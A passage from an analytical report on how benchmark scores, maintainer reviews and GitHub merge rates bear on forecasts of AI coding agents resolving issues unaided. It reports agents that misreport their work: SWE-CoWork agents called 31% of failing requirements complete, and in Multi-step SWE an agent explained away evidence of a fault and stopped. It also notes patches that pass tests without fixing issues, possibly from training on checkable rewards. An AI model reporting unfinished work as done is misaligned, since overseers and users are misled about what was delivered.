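| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more merges than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed without fixing the issue |
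| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Few more merges than 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer failed tests and more rejections for quality alone |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Better code quality than Opus 4 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, nine more patches passed the tests, but the merge rate barely rose. The newer model's patches worked more often, which is real progress, but many still needed tidying before a maintainer would merge them. METR thinks better prompts and tools could probably fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim that the models lack the ability to pass review. Patches that don't fix the issue are more worrying for a forecast, because following a style guide won't help an agent that has misunderstood the issue.

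METR describes the gap between Sonnet 4.5's two horizons as roughly sevenfold. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, wrote on X that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At those rates, closing such gaps would take between three and 20 months.

A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, which take 11 months at four months each or 19 months at 207 days each. Adding this delay to the earlier estimates for 80% success on three-day tasks moves them from May 2027 and January 2028 to about April 2028 and August 2029. This assumes that the gap is as wide for long tasks and newer models as it was for Sonnet 4.5 on short ones, and that the horizon measured by maintainers' standards grows as fast as the horizon measured by tests.

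The horizon estimates are rough because METR had to extrapolate beyond the data, as nearly all of these tasks are short. GPT-5's gap is almost twentyfold, which shows how much it can vary between models. METR considers it well established that tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but does not consider the exact amount settled.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The adjusted and unadjusted trends, worked back as above for the averages, imply that test scores rose about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates about 18. If this difference is real, a forecast based on test scores overestimates the pace of progress as well as the current level.

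The evidence for a slower pace is weak. It is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it changes a lot depending on which models and projects are included.

| Patches counted | Average gap in points (standard error) | How many points a year faster test scores rose (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
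| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a clear gap between test scores and merge decisions. But leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't a leader on release, cuts the difference in how fast the two improved by more than half. The error is then three times as large as the estimated difference. On scikit-learn, merge decisions improved faster than test scores.

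Even if test scores did rise faster than the merge rate in this period, they couldn't have kept doing so for long. The five models' average release date was April 2025. If both trends had continued in a straight line until October 2026, the agents would have passed the tests on nearly 100% of tasks, and the adjusted merge rate would have been about 61%. Test scores can't exceed 100%, and faulty tests would stop them before that, so any further rise in the merge rate would narrow the gap.

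### The earlier test on larger changes

The reference patches in the maintainer study changed about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), covered 18 issues whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

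An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. The table shows how many patches had each kind of fault.

| Fault | Four patches that passed the tests | Eleven patches that failed |
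|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or wrong documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

The patches that passed had nearly as many faults in tests, documentation and formatting as the ones that failed. One patch, which passed all 26 of the maintainers' tests, added a function to stdlib-js that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters when the project already had a function for this, added unnecessary checks, and neglected the tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person could fix all of this in 15 minutes.

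None of the 15 patches was mergeable, but only four of them had passed the tests. If maintainers would merge 39% of passing patches, as in the later study, they would still reject all four about one time in seven, so the two results are compatible.

In the earlier review, all four passing patches had too few tests, so any project that insists on tests would have rejected them all. Maintainers in the later study had to ignore tests, so its 39% merge rate is for the code alone. A project that also expects tests would have merged fewer patches.

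METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours that a maintainer took to do the whole job. A patch that passes the tests could therefore save a maintainer a lot of time, but it wouldn't resolve the issue without human help. These repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original fixes.

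METR suggests the faults may arise because AI companies train models with automatic rewards, such as for passing a test, so models may learn fastest whatever a computer can check. Documentation and readable code are harder to check. If other models can learn to judge them well enough to provide the reward, the gap should close. METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on these goals, which suggests they may be met at a similar pace to checkable ones, but with a delay.

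### How the review conditions affect a forecast

In the maintainer study, agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually can. If a forecast doesn't count a round of review comments as human help, METR's merge rates are too low for it, since many quality problems are easy to fix once somebody points them out. The rates are appropriate for a forecast that requires the first version to be good enough to merge.

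Merge rates on live projects can't show how much a round of feedback would add. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 717 pull requests by agents. It traced some of the successes to reviewers' feedback and to changes reviewers made themselves, and concluded that a pull request's outcome isn't enough to judge the agent.

The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on each pull request. METR couldn't run these on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers only that the patches had passed an automated grader. With the checks in place, an agent could find and correct its own formatting errors before anyone looked at the patch. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which each patch has to pass the test that had failed, a language model's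 review and continuous integration before it reaches a person.

Automatic checks would also catch patches that the maintainers accepted by mistake. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, cites a finding that 29.6% of plausible fixes turned out to be wrong or to break existing behaviour when researchers retested them more rigorously. It also cites a finding that many patches passed unit tests but failed a project's wider checks. Continuous integration would therefore probably raise the merge rate for agents that can read the results and try again, and lower it for those that can't.

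Maintainers had already fixed all of these old issues, which could have affected the results in two ways that wouldn't occur with open issues. A reviewer who remembered the project's solution might have judged a different one more harshly. Agents may also have seen that solution in training, which would make their patches look more like it.

The 95 tasks come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and none are from Django, which accounts for nearly half the benchmark. The agents passed the tests about as often on these tasks as on the full set, but Django's maintainers may be more or less strict than those of the three projects. The gap on pytest was more than twice the gap on scikit-learn, so a forecast for GitHub as a whole needs evidence from many more projects. METR expects agents to do better on the many projects that care less about documentation, formatting and tests. Standards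 could also change as maintainers review more AI-written code.

### Maintainers' criteria and the models of 2026

The newest model in METR's study came out before the improvement that Karpathy noticed in December 2025. The best evidence on later models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write its grading criteria, but tests and a language model do the grading, so it doesn't replicate METR's study.

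*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from 36 projects they maintain, with over 40 hours of work on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists the criteria that a patch should meet and marks as blockers those it must meet to be merged. The criteria cover whether the patch works, whether its tests would catch the bug, whether it changes more than it needs to, and whether it follows the project's conventions. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets, blockers included.

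In one task, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The program's output is the same, so a test of its behaviour would pass. But the code is correct only as long as LOG_WARNING sends its text to the same place as the old method, and a later change could break that. The maintainer classed this as a problem that blocks merging.

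| Version of FrontierCode | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, hardest 50 tasks (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0, hardest 100 tasks (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0, all 150 tasks (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| 2.0 (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |

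Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the scores for versions 1.1 and 2.0. Solutions to the version 2.0 tasks change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on the new version and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 21 points lower, so the stricter version also separates the leading models more clearly.

These scores understate how often the patches are mergeable by the maintainers' criteria. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for smaller faults, and no patch can score more than 100%, so the share of attempts that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score. For Opus 5.5 on version 2.0, that share is at least 45.5%, on tasks much harder than the typical SWE-bench issue.

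The share of these patches that a maintainer would merge is harder to estimate. Lu and colleagues don't report how often human patches that projects had merged would clear the blockers, and judging by METR's 68%, that rate could be far below 100%. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the merged code. Some of those pull requests would probably fail the benchmark, so its standard may be higher than the one maintainers apply.

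Outside checks on the benchmark are limited. Lu and colleagues claim that it wrongly passes 81% fewer bad patches than SWE-Bench Pro, but the figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

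## Whether success carries over to longer and vaguer work

Most of the scores and reviews so far come from short tasks with clear descriptions, but some issues take days, and real requests often leave out part of what the person wants. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test agents on longer or vaguer work. On these benchmarks, agents usually get most of each task right but finish far fewer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers chose and graded the tasks.

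### How long the benchmark tasks are

OpenAI's time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who already knows the code. Brand and Denain found that the estimates match the size of the reference patches well.

| Estimated time | Share of the 500 tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | three tasks | |

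Only the three longest tasks could take more than a working day. An agent could fail all three and still score 99.4%, so even a near-perfect score would be almost no evidence that it can resolve multi-day issues. Brand and Denain attribute the shortage of long tasks to the selection process. The tasks came from merged pull requests that also change a project's tests, which tend to fix small, isolated bugs. Human screening then removed issues with an unclear scope, including some that an engineer with more context might have solved.

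SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, which Scale Labs says "may require hours to days" of a professional's time and often involve changes to several files. That range is too wide to show how many of the tasks take multiple days. The tasks also come with detailed descriptions, which remove some of the work, since finding out what to build can take much of the time on a real project.

With that help, the best agents do well on longer tasks. OpenAI claims scores of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of long tasks, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. On SnowPR, where the human solutions averaged 262 lines, Opus 5 solved nearly every task at least once in three tries.

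The leading agents may also cope with larger tasks better than the rest. Cognition reports that solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 touch 67% more files than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 17% of its score between the two versions. SWE-2 lost more than half, falling from 50% to 23.9%, though it had scored less than five points below Opus 5.5 on version 1.1. Cognition raised its standards at the same time, so the larger tasks can't explain all of the decline.

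The number of lines changed is also a poor guide to working time. In METR's 2025 comparison, maintainers spent an average of 1.3 hours on changes of more than 500 lines, while SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take one to four hours changed only 50 lines on average. Doubling the length of a benchmark's patches therefore doesn't necessarily double the time its tasks take.

### Requests that leave out what the user wants

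*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares real requests to coding agents with benchmark tasks. The real requests come from *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The researchers took the first message of each session and dropped those that didn't ask for a code change, which left 718 prompts. They compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

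A language model sorted the contents of each text into categories. For a bug, these were the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour, the software environment, and anything else. For a new feature, they were the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else. In 88% of the real prompts, the developer gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions contained so little.

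Kim and colleagues then rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble the real prompts. They used only tasks whose original descriptions covered every category, so that they could remove one category at a time. Of the 1,229 tasks, 403 qualified, and quality checks cut these to 381 (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). They turned each task into a "family" of versions that differ in wording and detail but have the same hidden tests.

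Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions of the tasks three times each, in the same simple harness. On average they resolved 46.8% of the originals and 40.4% of the realistic versions, a drop of 6.4 points. Every model did worse on the realistic versions, by 4.0 to 8.0 points. The average resolution rate fell 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on feature requests.

Further tests on four of the models showed which information mattered:

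- Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report cost 8.0 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for all four models.
- Removing the reproduction steps, environment and other details cost 1.8 points in total, and none of these steps caused a significant fall.
- Removing the motivation from a feature request cost 3.4 points on average, though the loss was significant for only one model.
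- Rewriting a formal description in a casual style, with all the information kept, made no significant difference.

The desired behaviour probably matters so much because a bug report without it allows several fixes. If a user reports that a function crashes on empty input, the fix could return an empty list, return nothing or raise a clearer error, but the hidden tests may accept only one. So some of the lost points come from agents that chose a reasonable fix the tests didn't accept, and a human developer with the same short message would also have lost points.

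The seven models did not include the strongest ones of 2026. Each model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, 13.6% on average. If the best agents lost that average fraction, a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro would fall to about 69%. They could lose less, since better models may be better at guessing what a user wants. The measured loss could also understate the real loss, because a model that has memorized the original fix can fill in the missing behaviour.

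Developers who use an agent can watch its work and correct it, and sessions in *SWE-chat* average about ten prompts. Someone who files a GitHub issue, however, may not be around to answer questions, and many projects ask for reproduction steps. Typical issues are therefore probably clearer than opening messages to an agent but vaguer than benchmark descriptions, so an agent might lose less than 13.6% of its score on them.

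An agent can recover some of the missing information by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that models given vague tasks did up to 74% better when they could ask a simulated user questions. A relative gain of that size would raise a 20% success rate to about 35%. But the agent then needs somebody to answer, which would count as human help under some forecasts.

Breaking a task into a conversation doesn't by itself help agents resolve it. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, had agents work through 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in several steps instead of one. Costs roughly doubled, and the share of tasks resolved showed no consistent change. The descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro are already detailed, so the extra messages probably added little useful information.

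### Requirements that other people hold

On a larger job, the requirements may be spread across several people. *SWE-CoWork* (2026), by researchers at TokenWave AI in Palo Alto, tests whether agents can collect the requirements themselves. It has 101 assignments, each from a different real project, in 11 programming languages. For each one, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and knowledge.

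KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) describes assignments in which an agent gets a briefing of about 200 words and access to a project board, documents, chat histories and old code reviews. The requirements are spread among six colleagues on average. The agent has to find out who knows what, ask them, settle contradictions, write and test the code, and hand it over with a note. Hidden tests then check the result.

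The two best of the eleven models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. GPT-6 Astra completed eight of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a requirement to the colleague responsible for it. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests, so a manager who trusted the handover note would have accepted a lot of broken work.

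In one version, the researchers gave two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. The share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 points, but they completed no larger share of the assignments. Poor communication therefore caused many test failures, but it wasn't the main reason the agents failed to complete assignments. Even with all the requirements, they got something wrong in nearly every assignment.

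Faulty tests could have had the same effect. If many assignments contained a test that no reasonable solution would pass, better information would raise the share of tests passed but not the number of completed assignments. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken, so any new benchmark could have this problem. Faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole result, because over 90% of the assignments would need one. Checking how many assignments experienced developers can complete would help settle the question.

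According to Digitalic, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to ask specific questions when the answer could change the result. That should help with vague issues, but on SWE-CoWork, Astra's completion rate didn't rise even when it got answers to every question.

Companies also have rules that nobody writes into a request, and the ten Real-SWE tasks, taken from private codebases, involve such rules. Specific Labs graded 640 attempts by eight agents, and the best agent succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, or 31 of 80.

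### Tasks on which users had struggled

Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built CoDesign-Bench from requests that had gone badly. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that the researchers started with 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions. They looked for signs that the user was having trouble, such as rewording the same request, repeatedly adding instructions, or undoing the agent's edits by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these cases and wrote 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, between eight and nine per task. Software checked each finished program in a browser and reviewed its code.

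| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

The benchmark has two parts. In one, the agent makes a local change based on material such as an image, a recording or a document, and Astra completed 41% of these tasks. In the other, it makes connected changes across a whole codebase, and Astra completed 17.9%. These rates imply about 100 tasks in the first part and 173 in the second. All ten models did worse when a task involved three or four kinds of change instead of one or two. This suggests that multi-day issues would be harder still, since they are more likely to involve several connected changes.

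The 26.4% can't be read as the share of ordinary requests that Astra completes, because the researchers chose hard ones. If users struggle with one request in ten, and an agent completes 26.4% of those and 90% of the rest, it completes about 84% of all requests. If users struggle with one request in three and the completion rates stay the same, it completes about 69%. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so we can't estimate the overall rate without knowing how common hard requests are.

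Choosing tasks this way also affects how scores change over time. The original sessions used the agents available then, so the benchmark consists of tasks those agents did badly. A newer model may do well on them because it has improved, or because the earlier agent was unlucky and would have succeeded on a second try. Either way, the tasks will tend to be easier for newer models, so a rising score would partly reflect how the tasks were chosen.

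CoDesign-Bench is still useful evidence on whether reliable resolution is further off. A maintainer who hands over all of a project's issues includes the hard ones, and usually can't tell in advance which they are. If the benchmark's tasks are typical of those hard issues, the best model of autumn 2026 would still fail to finish about three in four of them.

### Why agents meet most requirements but finish few tasks

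The gap between partial and complete scores also appears beyond these two benchmarks. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building and running machine learning systems in real codebases. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports the results of a test by the payments company Stripe, in which agents add its payment system to other software.

| Benchmark | Agent | Average partial score | Complete |
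|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | about 63% of tests | 7.9% of assignments |
| CoDesign-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% of criteria | 26.4% of tasks |
| MLOps-Bench | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 68.7% of tests | 31.2% of tasks |
| Stripe's test | average over the runs | 78.1% | 29.4% of runs |

SWE-bench's grading is as strict as the last column's, but 60% of its tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so an agent that fixes the bug has usually met the whole requirement. Longer tasks have more requirements, so an agent has more chances to fail.

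The chance of failure compounds over requirements as it does over the steps of a run. If an agent has an independent chance p of meeting each of n requirements, its chance of meeting them all is pⁿ. At 90% per requirement, it would complete 59% of tasks with five requirements and 35% of tasks with ten. We should therefore expect the complete score to fall on longer tasks even if agents find each part of a long task no harder than a short task.

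CoDesign-Bench shows that failures aren't independent. At 69.9% per criterion and 8.5 criteria per task, the formula predicts that Astra would complete about 5% of the tasks. It completed 26.4%, so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. One misunderstanding can break several criteria at once, and an agent that understands a task tends to get most of it right. On the tasks it didn't complete, Astra met about 59% of the criteria on average ((69.9 − 26.4) / 73.6).

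SWE-CoWork differs from the formula in the opposite direction. An agent that met each of six independent requirements 63% of the time would complete 6% of assignments, close to the actual 8%. Raising the rate to 79%, about what Astra reached when it had all the requirements, should have raised completion to 24%, but completion didn't rise at all. The extra tests that Astra passed must have been in assignments where it still failed something else, perhaps one requirement that was much harder than the others.

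Partial scores are useful to a team that has someone to finish the work. An agent that meets 70% of the criteria may save that person several hours, depending on whether they can tell which 30% is missing. Only the complete score matters for the forecast that agents will resolve issues without human help.

A small improvement per requirement can also raise the complete score quickly. If failures were independent, an agent would need to meet about 92% of the criteria to complete half of the tasks with 8.5 criteria, and about 97% to complete 80% of them. Because failures cluster, the real figures should be somewhat lower. Complete scores on these benchmarks may therefore stay low for a while and then rise steeply, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro.

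### Many changes in a row

Another way to test longer work is to have an agent make successive changes to the same project, so that its earlier mistakes stay in the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) contains 280 chains of 20 requests. It counts a chain as complete if the code passes the tests after the twentieth request. A stricter count also requires that the agent never caused a passing test to fail.

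GPT-6 Astra completed 143 chains (51.1%) on its first attempt and 101 (36.1%) by the stricter count, which excludes the 42 chains where it broke something but repaired it by the end. The stricter figure matters for projects that release their software after every request, because their users would have received the broken versions.

A 51.1% success rate on chains of 20 requests corresponds to 96.7% success on each request, if every failure is permanent. That is a high rate for a single request, and much better than the results on CoDesign-Bench would suggest. But failures add up over a long project, so an agent that rarely fails on ordinary requests can still be a poor choice to leave alone with one for weeks.

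Retrying helped less than we might expect. With eight attempts at each of the 280 chains, Astra completed 179 (63.9%) at least once. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, it would have completed more than 99% of them. Astra failed all eight attempts at the other 101 chains, so its failures come more from particular chains it can't do than from bad luck. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds would get stuck on about a third of the chains.

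*BOBA* attributes many of the failures to how the agents test their work. They write tests for their own code, which may not do what the user asked for, and treat a request as complete when those tests pass. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which also has agents keep building on their own code, reports the same habit. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 51% and Grok 4.7 failed 86%.

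In one of these steps, Fable 5.1 had to write software that works out where the elements of a web page go. Its program passed every test the agent could see but got the size of "floats" (elements that text flows around) wrong. Only two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. In other sessions, the agent's output contained evidence of the fault, but it explained the evidence away or stopped anyway.

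Few of the failures were due to lack of time. When a model passed a step in one session and failed it in another, the two sessions lasted about equally long. Failing agents mostly stopped early because they judged the work complete. This matters for forecasts based on time horizons, since the ability to work for 16 hours doesn't help an agent that stops after two without noticing a fault in its work. The researchers can't say whether a larger budget would help, because the failing agents seldom used up the one they had.

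The failure rates in *Multi-step SWE* are far higher than the 3.3% per request implied by Astra's result on *BOBA*. The models are different, but the main reason is probably the size of the steps. A program that lays out web pages is a large piece of work with many details to get right. The number of steps in a project is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless we also know how big the steps are.

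Agents also do badly when they take over an ongoing project from someone else. *Take It From Here* (2026) gives agents a project's history and a current request. They have to find the earlier requirements that still apply, work out the project's state, and make the change. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, fully delivering four of the 37 requests (10.8%). Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code delivered two.

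The researchers also tried giving the agents only the parts of the history that seemed relevant. The six agents together delivered six of 222 requests this way, compared with 11 when they had the full history. With so few successes, the difference could be chance. Still, the result suggests that the length of the history wasn't what held the agents back, unless the filter removed something they needed.

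These results are hard to turn into a success rate for multi-day issues. *BOBA* counts requests and SWE-CoWork counts requirements, and neither converts directly into hours of skilled work. A multi-day GitHub issue also usually contains more detail than a 200-word briefing that leaves the rest scattered among six colleagues. But the agent has to break the issue into steps itself, while *BOBA* provides each request separately.

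Some much larger projects have gone well, including the rewrite of Bun. But Bun's creator directed that work, and the old version showed what the new one should do. The huge projects that Redwood Research described were also easy to check. A three-day issue in an unfamiliar project may be a hundredth of the size and still be harder for an agent to finish alone, because the agent gets no signal when it misunderstands a requirement.

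## What agents' pull requests on GitHub show

GitHub records the pull requests that agents produce on tasks that developers, rather than benchmark researchers, chose for them. This record covers far more work than any benchmark. But it starts when somebody opens a pull request, so it leaves out attempts that failed before then and most of the help that people gave the agent. Even if agents open a large share of all pull requests and projects merge most of them, that isn't direct evidence that agents already resolve ordinary issues.

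### Agents' share of pull requests in 2026

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), came out on 28 October. Pull requests that began as an agent's draft made up 17% of the total in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to a detailed account of the report's figures by the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports the same shares.

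Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Together with the percentages, this implies roughly 108 million pull requests of all kinds in March and up to 275 million in September. The number of pull requests with no detected agent therefore also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either people opened many more themselves, or GitHub failed to detect some of the agents' work.

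In February, projects merged 83% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. By September, the agents' rate had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others was still about 86%. The agents' changes also tended to be broader, with 87% touching several files, compared with 79% of the others.

Better agents could explain the rise, but so could a change in where people use them. According to @IT, about 55% of all commits since June went to new repositories, where the person who runs the agent is probably often the only one who decides what to merge. Suppose that in both February and September, developers merge 95% of agents' pull requests in their own projects, and maintainers merge 60% of those sent to other people's. (These rates are invented.) If the share of pull requests in developers' own projects grows from two thirds to six in seven, the overall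 rate rises from 83% to 90% with no improvement in the agents.

GitHub left out spam, its own staff and the bots it could identify. The merge figures probably include private projects, because GitHub limited only some of its other statistics to public ones. GitHub also sells a coding agent, Copilot, and launched a new Copilot product on the day the report came out (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests*).

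Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an independent count of public pull requests, gives lower and less steady figures. It found marks left by agents on 32.5% of the pull requests sampled up to 27 September, but the 31 October version put the share at 21%. Such a large drop in five weeks probably reflects the sampling more than a change in what developers did. Both sources support the claim that agents now start a large share of pull requests, but neither shows how many issues the agents resolved.

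### The AIDev dataset

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public collection that records which agent opened each pull request and what happened to it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, covered more than 456,000 pull requests that five agents opened in 61,000 repositories. The agents were Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

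Researchers usually work with a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). These date from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, so they come from much weaker models than those of late 2026.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of the agents' pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that the rest were either closed without merging (21.6% of the total) or still open (6.9%). Merge rates were highest for documentation (84%) and lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined the 8,106 bug fixes separately and found a merge rate of 65.0%.

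| Agent | Whose account opens the pull request | Pull requests | Merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | the developer's | 21,799 | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Cursor | the developer's | 1,541 | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude Code | the developer's | 459 | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Devin | the agent's own | 4,827 | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Copilot | the agent's own | 4,970 | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| All five | | 33,596 | 71.5% | 65.0% |

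Codex opened 65% of these pull requests, so the overall merge rate largely reflects Codex's results. Projects merged 51% of the other four agents' pull requests and 46% of their bug fixes.

The table also suggests that the agent's ability isn't the main reason for the differences. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, and that developer can often merge the result. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. The merge rate is 81% for the first three agents combined and 48% for the other two.

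Later releases of AIDev are larger but not much more recent. The fourth version has 2.7 million pull requests, 71,677 of them in projects with more than 100 stars, and adds Google's agent Jules. The copy that *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) used, downloaded at the end of August 2026, stops in October 2025, two months before the improvement that Karpathy noticed in agents.

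The ranking of the agents changes in the newer data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate each agent's chance of having a pull request merged, and ranks Claude Code first at 84.3% and Codex second at 73.5%. These are modelled estimates rather than simple shares, so they don't show that Claude Code improved by 25 points. An agent's rank clearly depends on the period and the method.

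The fourth version also shows the rough trend for one kind of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,262 pull requests that aimed to make software faster. Of the 1,105 that had been merged or closed, 57% were merged. The monthly rate stayed between 53% and 69% from May to October 2025, while benchmark scores rose quickly.

### Why a merge rate is not a resolution rate

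To estimate what share of issues agents resolve, we would need to know how many they attempted. AIDev contains only the attempts that turned into pull requests. A developer who gets a useless patch from an agent can delete it without leaving any record on GitHub.

For example, suppose a developer gives an agent 100 issues and ends up with 50 good patches, 20 of which needed several rounds of correction. The developer recognises and discards 40 of the 50 bad patches, then submits the remaining 60 patches as pull requests. If the maintainers merge only the 50 good ones, the merge rate is 83%. The agent has helped to resolve 50% of the issues, and it has resolved 30% without help.

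Nachuma and Zibran note that AIDev doesn't distinguish pull requests that an agent submitted on its own from those a person asked for, so they treat all of them alike. People also choose which issues to give to agents, and they presumably avoid the ones they expect the agent to fail.

Some of the help agents get from people is visible on GitHub after the pull request opens. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged ones, a reviewer had asked for specific changes and the agent had made them. Nachuma and Zibran did not choose the sample purely at random, so the share of merged pull requests with such changes is certainly lower in the whole dataset. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), cited by Qi and colleagues, found that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but that people had revised nearly half of those first.

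Many other pull requests had no visible review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the smaller AIDev set were merged within six minutes of opening. Among merged pull requests that received no review or comment, 80% were merged within six minutes. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for those that received a review or comment.

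Nobody can review much code in six minutes. The developer may have tested the patch and decided to accept it before opening the pull request, without GitHub recording it, or nobody may have checked it. Either way, a fast merge doesn't show that an independent maintainer judged the agent's work to be good.

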